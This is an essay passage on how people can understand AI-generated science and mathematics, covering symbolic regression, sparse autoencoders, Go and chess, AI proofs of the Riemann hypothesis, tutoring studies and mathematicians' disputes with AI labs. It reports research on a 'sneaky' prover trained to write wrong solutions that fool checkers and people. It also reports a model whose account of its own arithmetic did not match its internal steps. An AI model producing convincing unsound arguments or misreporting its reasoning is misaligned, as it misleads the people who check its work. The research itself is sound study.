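Players with access to the software could have improved by understanding its ideas or by memorising its moves. Every game of Go starts from an empty board, so a professional can prepare the opening at home. Choi and colleagues found the largest gains early in the game, where such preparation helps most. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* points to a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a program, and suggests that people may be copying the program.

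Shin and colleagues report that moves never seen before became more common after AlphaGo and became associated with better play. Before AlphaGo, new moves had on average contributed less to good play than familiar ones. The change may reflect understanding, but it could also reflect memorisation, because a move counts as novel if it has not appeared in earlier games between people. A player who memorises a program's opening at home and is the first to use it in a tournament has played a novel move without inventing anything. New moves have also begun to appear earlier in games, as one would expect if many of them came from prepared openings.

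Memorised openings therefore probably account for a good part of the gain, but we can't tell from these results how much. A better test would check whether moves have also improved in middle-game positions that neither player could have prepared. Researchers could also show a professional one of the program's recommended moves and ask whether it would still be good if a nearby stone were somewhere else, since someone who had only memorised the opening would have to guess.

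Professionals have learned at most a small part of what the programs can do. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185, while no human player has passed 3,900. By the usual formula, a player rated 3,900 could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

### From games to theories

In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter doubts that chess is a good guide to science. A stronger chess program cannot change how the pieces move, whereas a more powerful scientific system could change the concepts people use to describe the world. When AlphaZero gives up its queen to exploit a weak pawn, grandmasters already know what queens and weak pawns are, so they have to learn only a new way of combining familiar ideas. A student of gases who has never heard of molecules has more to learn, and a few worked examples might not be enough.

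Games also make it easy to produce lessons and mark the answers. AlphaZero can supply as many positions as a teacher wants, with a better answer to each than any person could give. This is almost as easy in some sciences. Krenn and colleagues can simulate any change to their gravitational-wave detectors, so they could teach physicists the idea behind one design, ask them to predict how sensitive other designs would be with heavier mirrors, and use the simulation to mark their answers. An astronomer with records of only a dozen rare events couldn't teach or test people this way.

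Chess and science differ most in what counts as success. A chess player benefits from finding the right move even if she cannot explain why it works, but a scientist who uses a rule without knowing why it holds cannot tell when it will fail, as the ideal gas law does at high density. An experiment on teaching a scientific theory should therefore grade people's reasons as well as their predictions, and include cases where the rule fails.

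The method of testing concepts on another network first should carry over more easily. In some parts of mathematics or physics, perhaps only a few dozen people know enough to learn a new idea, and their time is scarce. A weaker network could help choose which ideas and examples to show them, but it could not replace them, because an example that teaches a network may not teach a person.

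## Tools that make machine results readable

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts saw positions and moves without any explanation in words. A scientist who wants to learn from a trained network or an enormous proof usually needs something she can discuss with colleagues, such as an equation, a list of named features or an argument in prose. Researchers have tools that produce all of these, but it is hard to tell a good explanation from one that only reads well.

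### Searching for a short formula

Symbolic regression starts with random formulas built from the variables, constants and operations that a scientist allows. The software measures how badly each one fits the data, keeps the better ones, alters them or swaps parts between them, and repeats this many thousands of times. A longer formula can nearly always fit more closely, so the software also charges for length:

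score = error + λ × number of symbols.

Lower scores are better, and λ sets how much error an extra symbol has to remove to be worth including.

Suppose a laboratory measures a gas at volumes of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 litres and finds pressures of 12.1, 5.9, 4.1, 2.9 and 2.1. The software might consider these formulas:

| Formula for the pressure | Symbols | Mean squared error | Prediction at 8 litres |
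|---|---|---|---|
| 5.42 | 1 | 12.8 | 5.4 |
| 12/V | 3 | 0.01 | 1.5 |
| 11.1 − 1.78V | 5 | 3.4 | −3.1 |
| A polynomial with powers up to V⁴ | 17 | 0 | 33.1 |

If λ is 0.01, 12/V scores best, with 0.04 against 0.17 for the polynomial. If λ is zero, the polynomial scores best because it passes through every point, including the measurement errors, and it predicts that the pressure will rise sharply at 8 litres. If λ is 10, the constant scores best and the software misses the law. Many programs therefore print the best formula of each length and let a person choose.

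The search gets much harder as the number of variables grows. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) made it easier by first training a network to predict the density of a clump of dark matter from the clumps around it. The network computes a short list of numbers for each neighbouring clump, then combines the lists to make its prediction. A penalty during training pushes most of those numbers towards zero. The researchers then searched separately for a formula for each neighbour's numbers and a formula for how the network combines them, which is far easier than searching for the whole formula at once.

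They also repeated the work with the densest fifth of the clumps hidden during training. The formula was slightly less accurate than the network on the remaining clumps, with an average error of 0.081 against 0.063, but much more accurate on the hidden ones, with 0.089 against 0.142. This line of work produced the equation that Kyle Cranmer, one of the team, said was missing its story.

Astronomers estimate the mass of a galaxy cluster from the way its hot gas distorts the faint background radiation left over from the early universe. In *Augmenting Astrophysical Scaling Relations with Machine Learning*, Wadekar, Thiele and colleagues (2023) ran symbolic regression on simulated clusters. The resulting formula multiplies the usual estimate by 1 − Ac, where c measures how concentrated the gas is and A is a constant. For large clusters, this reduced the scatter in the estimated masses by 20 to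 30 per cent. The researchers explained that the new factor helps because it gives less weight to the clusters' cores, which vary more than their outskirts.

The software can use only the variables that people give it, and it will return a formula whether or not there is a law to find. Vafa and colleagues got five different formulas for the force on a planet from five samples of the same network's predictions. Repeating the search on fresh samples is an easy way to catch this sort of failure. Errors caused by a narrow range of data are harder to notice. Someone who measured only thin gases would get 12/V every time, and the output would not show that this formula fails when the gas is dense.

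### Splitting a network's activity into features

Symbolic regression works best when the variables already mean something to people, which they usually don't inside a large network. A single number there may respond to several unrelated things, probably because the network represents more distinctions than it has numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these distinctions. It rewrites the list of numbers x in one layer as a sum:

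x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Here b is a fixed list and each d is a direction of length 1, which the autoencoder learns. Each f is the strength of one feature, and can't be negative. The autoencoder computes it from x by taking a weighted sum, adding a constant and replacing any negative result with zero. Training adjusts all these values to make

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

as small as possible, where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards using few features.

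For example, suppose a layer has only two numbers, which are (3, 4) for some input, and b is zero. An autoencoder with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs strengths of 3 and 4, a total of 7, to rebuild this list. If it also has the direction (0.6, 0.8), it can rebuild the list from that direction alone with a strength of 5, so the penalty favours the single feature. Researchers then look at the inputs on which the feature is strongest and guess what it represents.

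In *InterPLM*, Elana Simon and James Zou (2024) applied the method to ESM-2, a network that learned about proteins by filling in missing amino acids. They compared its features with biologists' labels for proteins in a public database. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched known concepts, such as binding sites, and these features covered up to 143 concepts. At most 46 of the network's individual neurons in a layer matched a known concept, and they covered only 15 concepts.

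One feature responded to the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. It also responded strongly to a protein that had no such label in the database. A second database confirmed that the protein contains the pattern, so the first database was missing a label, but the finding was not new to biology. Simon and Zou also found coherent features that matched no existing label. These might be machine-only concepts, but laboratory tests would be needed to show what the corresponding parts of the proteins do.

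Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) did the same with Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all kinds of organisms. They found features that mark the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of a gene, and others that mark the remains of viruses in bacterial genomes. The boundary features also worked on the woolly mammoth genome. They are useful for labelling genomes, but they match a concept biologists already had.

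A list of features can mislead readers about what a network has learned. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of a language model with the same data, changing only the random starting values. In one autoencoder with about 131,000 features, only 30 per cent were shared between runs. Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models whose values they had set at random. By the usual automatic scores, the features were about as interpretable as those of trained models. A random model has learned nothing, so the apparent meaning must have come largely from patterns in the text.

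A sensible label is weak evidence that the network uses a feature. The evidence is stronger if the feature reappears after retraining the autoencoder, is missing from a randomised network, and, when its strength is changed, alters the output as expected from its label.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers can train a model to produce clearer work instead of relying on features and formulas that come from outside it. Training that rewards only right answers does nothing to keep written reasoning legible. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to correct this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*.

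The researchers used grade-school math problems with known answers. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a written solution was correct. A much stronger model, the prover, wrote the solutions in one of two roles. It earned reward for solutions that the verifier rated highly, which had to be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and repeated the cycle. A helpful prover that skips steps earns little reward, because the verifier can't distinguish its solutions from sneaky ones.

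OpenAI reported that when a model was trained hard for correctness alone, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging its solutions as they did judging less optimised ones. But during prover-verifier training, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. This training used a small verifier model and no human judgements, so the verifier was a reasonable stand-in for a hurried person.

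The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) suggests avoiding this tax by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other learns to translate the finished solution into a form that a weaker model can check. This removes the solver's incentive to avoid methods that are hard to explain.

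As the game's training went on, people also got worse at judging the sneaky solutions. Besides making sound arguments easier to accept, the procedure produces unsound arguments that are harder to reject. Developers would not release the sneaky version, but its success shows that a solution can look clear and still be wrong.

Checking a proof also doesn't always lead to understanding it. A solution to a school problem is so short that someone who has checked each step has usually understood it. But a person could check every line of EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture and still not understand the overall argument. A verifier that checks only correctness does not reward the prover for pointing out the main idea.

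### Asking for an explanation

*Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models should answer a lost reader's questions as a colleague would. The model would work out what the user already knows, choose what to explain next, test whether she has followed and change its approach if she has not. For example, someone studying the Riemann proof might ask why it needs such a long chain of theta lifts. The model could first find out whether she knows what a theta lift is, then take her through a shorter chain with only two lifts.

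Kim and colleagues propose treating explanation as teaching and measuring success by what the student comes to understand. They hope people could learn superhuman concepts this way, but they report no trial of the method. They say trials would be difficult because the person's questions are part of the method. Two people therefore receive different explanations, and either the person or the model could be at fault for a bad result. Kim and colleagues think the approach is unsuitable for high-stakes safety work with a model that may be deceptive, because it relies on the model's cooperation.

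Even a sincere explanation from a machine might not describe how it reached its result. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a version of Claude adds 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the size of the answer, another determined that the last digit had to be 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is clear and correct but is not what they had found inside the model.

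Whether this matters depends on what the reader wants to understand. The schoolbook account explains why 36 + 59 = 95, but not how Claude gets the answer. *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* (2026) gives a similar example from mathematics. It contains three theorems that a system called AxiomProver had proved in Lean, given only their statements. The human authors then wrote the paper for human readers, without using AI. They say that turning a Lean file into readable prose is difficult, because it is code for a type-checker, and warn that their narrative may at first glance look unlike the machine's proofs. A reader who follows a correct written proof still understands the theorem, even if the machine proved it differently.

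Errors matter more in an explanation of a trained model, because there is often no independent argument for the model's predictions. If a network predicts that an alloy will crack, and the explanation gives a tidy reason that played no part in the prediction, an engineer may learn nothing from it about the network or the alloy.

### Guides to the Riemann proof

A few days after Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said that mathematicians "don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). By then people had begun to build guides to the proof, nearly all of them with the help of AI.

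Some people rewrote the code itself. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, only one of the more than 175,000 files in the original contained comments. A volunteer project found that the final argument took up 6.6 per cent of the proof. The rest built the tools that argument needed, many of them established theories that Lean's library lacked, so a number theorist who already knows those theories has much less to learn than the line count suggests. But when the volunteers tried to delete everything the final theorems did not use, they could remove at most about 8 per cent, and their reduced version never compiled.

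Luke Sernau's group at Anthropic made much more progress by changing the structure. Sernau expanded the definitions into one long argument, looked for simplifications that spanned the old files, and then reorganized the result. Some parts needed completely new arguments. The group's more readable edition has 801 files, with documentation and a guide for readers. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, and no mathematician had read the whole edition when it was released.

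With Claude and two other AI systems, Rubinstein (2026) wrote *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a guide to the proof in the style of classical number theory. It grew from 164 pages to 265 in a day. The guide reduces the proof's main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, and works through the simplest case in full. Numbering the gaps is good practice because it shows readers exactly where the explanation stops and they must rely on the Lean code.

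*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* marks its gaps too. It divides the argument into 14 components and links 107 definitions and theorems to their lines of code. A separate machine check covers the step from the hard estimate to the Riemann hypothesis, taking the estimate as an assumption. The site opens with a graph of a sum over the primes up to ten million and the band that the sum must stay inside if the hypothesis is true.

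Naskręcki (2026) built a more general tool that opens machine-checked proofs about arithmetic in a web browser. A reader can trace what each statement depends on and switch between exact formulas and a more readable notation. Switching matters because the readable notation can hide a detail the proof depends on.

Other maps give an impression of the whole proof but explain none of it. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador asked whether proofs found with AI draw on more of mathematics than human ones do. With Claude's help, he sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof came first on both his measures. Its steps were spread as widely as if divided evenly among 12 fields, and 29 per cent of the links between steps joined different fields. But he assigned steps to fields based on the names of files and the results in them, and did this more roughly for two of the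 proofs. He warns that he is not a mathematician and that software generated everything. Counting links also can't show whether the argument depends on a connection or a better proof would drop it.

At the beginner's end, the biologist Casey Dunn had an AI model make an interactive site, Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*. It begins with the sum

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

which comes to about 1.645 when s is 2. When s is a complex number, each term becomes an arrow, and the site places the arrows tip to tail. The real part of s sets the lengths of the arrows and the imaginary part sets how far each one turns. A visitor can drag s to the left and watch the arrows shrink more slowly, so that the spiral takes longer to close. This lets her try out what-if questions for herself. Only one of the eight chapters is about the proof, and most of the others teach what the hypothesis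 says, which a reader needs before any explanation of why it is true can help.

Tools can reduce how much a person must read just to find out what a machine has proved, but someone must still be able to judge what is left. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured one laboratory's release of formal proofs, which came to about 21.6 million bytes. To judge whether the formal statements meant what the laboratory claimed, a person had to read only 0.263 per cent of the code. The 223 lines meant to express a conjecture of Alain Connes about von Neumann algebras can be read quickly, but deciding whether they express it correctly takes a specialist in that subject who also reads Lean fluently and can spare several days. According to the laboratory's own records, no human expert in the field had done this.

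### The illusion of understanding

A reader's feeling that she understands the proof after reading one of these guides is poor evidence that she does. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked Yale graduate students to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The students' ratings fell after they wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, and fell further after they tried to answer a question that required real knowledge of the mechanism, such as how to pick the lock.

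Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as the capitals of countries or the plots of films. People notice at once when they don't know a capital, but they can picture a key turning in a lock without knowing how the lock works. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that the illusion arises partly because people can see many of a device's parts while it works, and mistake what they see for what they know. A visual explainer also shows its parts on the screen, so someone who has watched the arrows curl may find, after closing the browser, that she can't say what made them turn.

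In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett apply the idea to research. They argue that AI tools appeal to scientists because the tools seem to make up for human limits on time, attention and objectivity, and that this appeal makes scientists trust them too readily. A scientist may mistake a tool's accurate prediction or fluent explanation for her own understanding. She may believe she is exploring every testable hypothesis when she is exploring only those that can be tested with the tool. She may also think the tool is neutral, although it reflects the viewpoints in its data and those of its designers. Messeri and Crockett warn that scientists could therefore produce more research while understanding less.

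Messeri and Crockett support this with a review of how researchers propose to use AI and of earlier work in psychology. They did not measure whether scientists who use AI overrate their understanding more than scientists who use textbooks, so the size of the problem is unknown. AI explanations could make it worse because a language model can write equally smooth prose whether or not it is right, so readers lose the warning they often get when a confused author writes a confused paragraph.

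A formal certificate beside a flawed written explanation adds to readers' false confidence in the explanation. Bastounis and colleagues consider what would happen if mathematicians accepted an incorrect written proof of the Riemann hypothesis because of a correct Lean proof that did not match it. They would rightly believe the theorem but completely misunderstand why it holds. The incorrect proof could also end up in the training data for later systems.

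### Checks that would catch it

People can often directly test an explanation's claims about what does and does not matter in a machine or an experiment. Krenn and colleagues did this by making their simulated mirrors too heavy for light to move, and researchers can test whether a feature matters by changing its strength.

People can run the steps of some proofs as a computer program. Scardicchio and Sondhi (2026), in *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport*, did this with a demanding human proof about a disordered chain of quantum spins in which heat does not flow normally. The proof simplifies the description of the chain one step at a time and shows that, on rare stretches, this can continue without a breakdown called a resonance. Scardicchio and Sondhi ran the steps on random chains of up to 32 spins. When the disturbance to the chain was weak, new resonances became rapidly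 less common with each step, as the argument requires. For the weakest disturbances tested, the chance of avoiding resonances altogether was six to seven orders of magnitude higher than the minimum the proof guarantees.

They could not have learned that from a line-by-line check. They recommend such "human friendly" tests for AI-generated proofs, including formally checked ones. The method needs a proof that constructs something a computer can calculate, and testing a finite number of cases never proves a general theorem. But running the mechanism described in an account is a good way to find out if it is the wrong one.

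Researchers should test the reader's understanding separately, and grade her answers against the model's behavior rather than the explanation she has just read. Suppose a guide says that a feature detects zinc-binding sites in proteins, but the feature responds to histidine, an amino acid common at those sites. A student who has learned the guide thoroughly will correctly answer every question based on it. Researchers will expose the error only if they show her proteins that have histidines but no zinc site, ask her to predict what the model will do, and compare her prediction with the model's response.

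Mathematicians could test their understanding of a proof with planted mistakes, which the sneaky prover could supply. Rozenblit and Keil's procedure takes even less effort. Before anyone says she understands the Riemann proof, she can put the guide away and write down from memory why the hard estimate holds.

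## Education and the organisation of research

A reader needs years of training in number theory before she can explain why the hard estimate in the Riemann proof holds. The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that each generation of researchers must learn more than the last before it can add anything new. He calls this the burden of knowledge. Researchers can respond by training for longer or specialising more narrowly, and narrower specialists have to work in larger teams.

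Jones found all three trends in American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. The age at which inventors got their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. Teams grew by about 17 per cent per decade, and inventors became less likely to switch fields. In a separate study, Jones estimated that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors began to produce major ideas about eight years later at the end of the century than at its start.

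Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi (2007) found that teams also grew in mathematics, which needs little equipment, so more expensive laboratory equipment is unlikely to be the only reason for the trend. Between the 1950s and 2000, the share of mathematics papers with more than one author rose from 19 to 57 per cent. Cheap travel and email probably account for some of this rise, so the trends are consistent with Jones's argument but don't prove it.

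A simple calculation shows what the argument predicts when results arrive faster. Suppose a student would need five years to learn what her field knows today, and every year the field adds material that takes another g years to learn. She catches up after T years, where

T = 5 + gT, so T = 5/(1 − g).

If g is 0.1, she reaches the frontier after about five and a half years. If g is 0.5, she needs ten years, and if it is 1 or more, she never gets there. (Students skip most of what their field publishes, so g counts only the material they can't do without.)

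She can still specialise. If g is 1 for the whole field and she learns only half of it, both numbers halve, and she reaches the frontier of her half in 2.5/(1 − 0.5) = 5 years. But as results arrive faster, she has to choose smaller and smaller parts, and the field needs more people to cover them all. Better explanations that let her learn the whole field in half the time would also halve both numbers, and she wouldn't have to specialise. For example, anyone can read the molecular derivation of the gas law in a few minutes, though physicists took generations to arrive at it.

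### What teaching can add

Schooling makes people better at the kind of reasoning that intelligence tests measure. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and found an average gain of about 3.4 IQ points per extra year of schooling. Pupils who do well on such tests tend to stay at school longer, so the studies used three methods to separate the effect of schooling from that tendency. Studies that compared people who had scored equally well before some of them got more schooling found a gain of about 1.2 points per year. Studies that used laws raising the school-leaving age found about 2.1 points. Studies that compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling, found about 5.2 points.

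If an extra year of school raised everyone's IQ score by 3.4 points, the share of people above 130 would rise from 2.3 to 3.8 per cent. That could mean many more potential researchers, but only if high scorers gain as much as everyone else and the gain carries over to research. The meta-analysis does not establish either condition, and it does not show that ten extra years would add 34 points.

Better tutoring could shorten training. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Gregory Kestin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 194 students on an introductory physics course at Harvard. For one topic, half the students worked at home with an AI tutor while the others solved problems together in class with help from instructors. For a second topic, the groups swapped. Tests before and after each lesson suggested that students learned more than twice as much from the tutor as in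 class, and they typically spent 49 minutes with it, compared with an hour in class. The instructors had written step-by-step solutions for the tutor and told it to reveal one step at a time. Students took the second test straight after each lesson, so the trial does not show how much they remembered later.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested pupils after taking the AI away. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school practised mathematics in one of three ways: with only their notes and textbooks, with an ordinary chatbot, or with a chatbot that gave hints prepared by teachers and was told not to reveal the answer. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48 per cent and the chatbot with hints raised them by 127 per cent. In a later exam without help, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17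 per cent lower than those who had used only notes and textbooks, while those who had received hints scored about the same as the textbook group.

Many pupils had asked the ordinary chatbot for the answer, and it was right only about half the time. They did not think they had learned less than their classmates, an illusion of understanding that showed up only in the exam.

Adults can make the same mistake. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library they had not used before. Half had an AI assistant. On a later quiz, taken without the assistant, that half averaged 50 per cent and the other half averaged 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The programmers with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could easily be due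 to chance.

Scores on the quiz seemed to depend on how the programmers used the assistant. Those who handed over the coding, or kept asking the assistant to fix their errors, averaged less than 40 per cent. Those who asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code it had written, averaged 65 per cent or more. But these groups had only two to seven members each, and the programmers had chosen their own methods, so the stronger programmers may have been the ones who asked better questions.

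In these studies, the main difference between gain and loss is whether the student does the step she is supposed to learn. She still has to do it when she gets a hint, but not when she gets a finished answer. Accuracy matters too, although a student who copies a correct answer still skips the step. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than the 2023 chatbots in the two classroom trials.

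Both of the tutors that gave hints used solutions written by teachers who already understood the material. Nobody can write such solutions for a result that nobody understands, so these trials show how AI could help students reach the frontier of human understanding, but not how it could help anyone understand results beyond it.

Institutions may also lose interest in training people. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, points out that if an AI system does in hours what a doctoral student does in three years, a university can raise its output by hiring fewer students and buying more computing power. The harm comes later, when too few people know enough to correct the system's mistakes. Supervisors also teach things that are hard to write down, such as which questions are worth asking and when to distrust a result. Heidari and Mohseni therefore want new researchers to use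 their field's methods without AI until they are competent, and cite the programming experiment in support.

### Rewarding people who explain

Even a field with plenty of trained people needs some of them to spend time explaining results, and they have little reason to when credit goes to whoever gets a result first. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls that he announced his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk, after he had left academia. He hoped a young mathematician would write it up, but later realised that by claiming the result he had removed the incentive to do so.

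William Thurston described in a 1994 essay how his work drove mathematicians away from a field in this way. In the 1970s he proved a series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a few years, mathematicians were telling students to avoid the subject because Thurston was using up its open problems. He thought plenty remained to be done, but his papers were hard to follow for anyone without his background. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he worked much harder to explain his methods and left theorems for other people to prove, and that field grew.

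AI companies can now do this to many fields at once. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If a specialist needed three months to understand and explain each family, the whole release would take 93 years of work.

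Heidari and Mohseni propose that funders pay for such work and universities credit it. They would judge researchers on a few works that the researchers choose themselves, and give more credit than now for textbooks, review articles and teaching. They would also judge supervisors by what their former students go on to do independently, since AI makes it easy to inflate the number of papers a supervisor and student publish together.

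Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. If so, understanding matters even to funders who care only about useful answers and might see it as a luxury.

If universities counted expository papers as they now count theorems, people would soon use AI to write many fluent guides that they could not defend themselves. Nobody can reliably check whether an author used AI, so Heidari and Mohseni suggest testing whether she can explain and defend her work without it. Universities could do this in oral examinations and job talks, and examiners could ask a student to analyse data on the spot or criticise a paper she has not seen. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that Terence Tao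 and other mathematicians also want stronger oral defences.

An oral test works only if the examiners understand the subject, and few people do. Scientific American reports that journal editors are already receiving more AI proofs than they can vet, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that journals will have to limit how many papers each author may submit. The tests would also fail people who are making an honest effort to understand a result but have not finished. Levent Alpöge admits that he could not yet defend every part of the Riemann proof, and mathematicians would have lost a great deal if he had waited to share it until he could. It makes more sense to require a defence for a degree, or for credit for explaining a result, than for making the result public.

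### What the mathematicians asked for

The most detailed demands come from Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026), in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. They warn that companies may steer research towards problems that suit automation, and that mathematicians could permanently lose some of their understanding of the field. They want human authors to take sole responsibility for correctness and citations. They suggest that mathematical societies require a human description of any central argument that a machine has found, and insist on publication in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings or books. They also call for public laboratories, financially independent of industry, to study automated mathematics.

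Three months later, and three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified, ideally until students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies use the same problems as benchmarks and rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. The medallists fear that producing true statements in this way, faster and faster, could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They accept that AI could also speed up genuine understanding.

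They also argue that people learn by working on problems, whether or not they solve them. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) gives an example. Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He began with the differences between neighbouring cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 and 6. He did not prove the theorem, but he discovered that repeatedly taking differences always ends in a constant, which is 3 × 2 × 1 for cubes, 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 for fourth powers, and so on.

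A student today may have less time to learn from a problem before a machine solves it. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* describes how Stadlmann, a young mathematician, published a result about the gaps between prime numbers. Within days, several AI companies announced stronger versions. Tao was relieved that she had published first.

By 16 September, more than 7,200 people had signed the medallists' declaration, but some mathematicians thought it blamed the wrong people. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that universities have long rewarded people for producing papers and should not be surprised that machines now do it efficiently. He thinks the medallists wasted a chance to demand different rewards. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to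 Something Else*, agrees that the companies' goals conflict with understanding, but says mathematicians have not looked after students and ideas well either. Both criticisms strengthen the case for changing what universities reward, which mathematicians can do without the companies' consent.

### How the laboratories replied

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gave his own view in the other response that Proofs and Prompts published. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand, and no one person can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof spread over thousands of pages. Many mathematicians may have to work together to interpret what an AI system produces. He thinks this could be useful because it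 would force them to decide what is worth understanding.

The history of that classification only partly supports Nguyen. Mathematicians rely on it without knowing the whole proof. But a small group of experts has been writing a more orderly version since the 1980s, partly out of concern that the people who understand the original are growing old, and it still has not finished. A community can interpret a large proof, but it needs decades and people willing to do the work, and the medallists worry that AI will leave mathematics with fewer such people.

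Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the Navier–Stokes problem after word of his research spread, and of copying his approach. OpenAI denied having had any access to his work, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Before its October release, the company consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group had asked AI companies to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind them, and not to use them for marketing.

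OpenAI met some of these requests. It published estimates of the computing power and, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI did not name the model or publish the prompts. OpenAI promised better exposition and citations in future releases, and money for workshops and conferences on understanding AI results. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the advisory group, which did not endorse the results, called publication a first step in human understanding.

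Hindustan Times reports that many mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October accused the laboratories of flooding the field with almost impenetrable papers while keeping other results secret, and of breaking promises to be more open. Kevin Buzzard told the meeting that the laboratories were doing only one part of the job. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced three more results and released the proofs of two. For the third, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles, is mathematically well defined. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

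A company can meet critics' demands to publish both faster and more slowly by waiting to announce a result until it is ready to release the proof. Announcing a result without its proof is the worst choice for other researchers, since it discourages them from working on the problem but gives them nothing to study. Companies that do this repeat Bessis's mistake with his theorem on a much larger scale.

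Heidari and Mohseni add that companies should not release results faster than people can examine them. A slower pace would help only if someone used the extra time to write the results up, because mathematicians cannot understand a proof that a company has not released. Competing companies also have little reason to wait. Paying people to explain results would not require companies to slow down, but companies that provide the money may choose results that make their models look good. Public laboratories, such as those Alper and colleagues propose, could choose which results to explain independently of the companies.

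### More people with the same limits

If these measures work, more people will reach the frontier of research, and sooner. They will also have learned more concepts that, like kinetic energy, let them treat several quantities as one.

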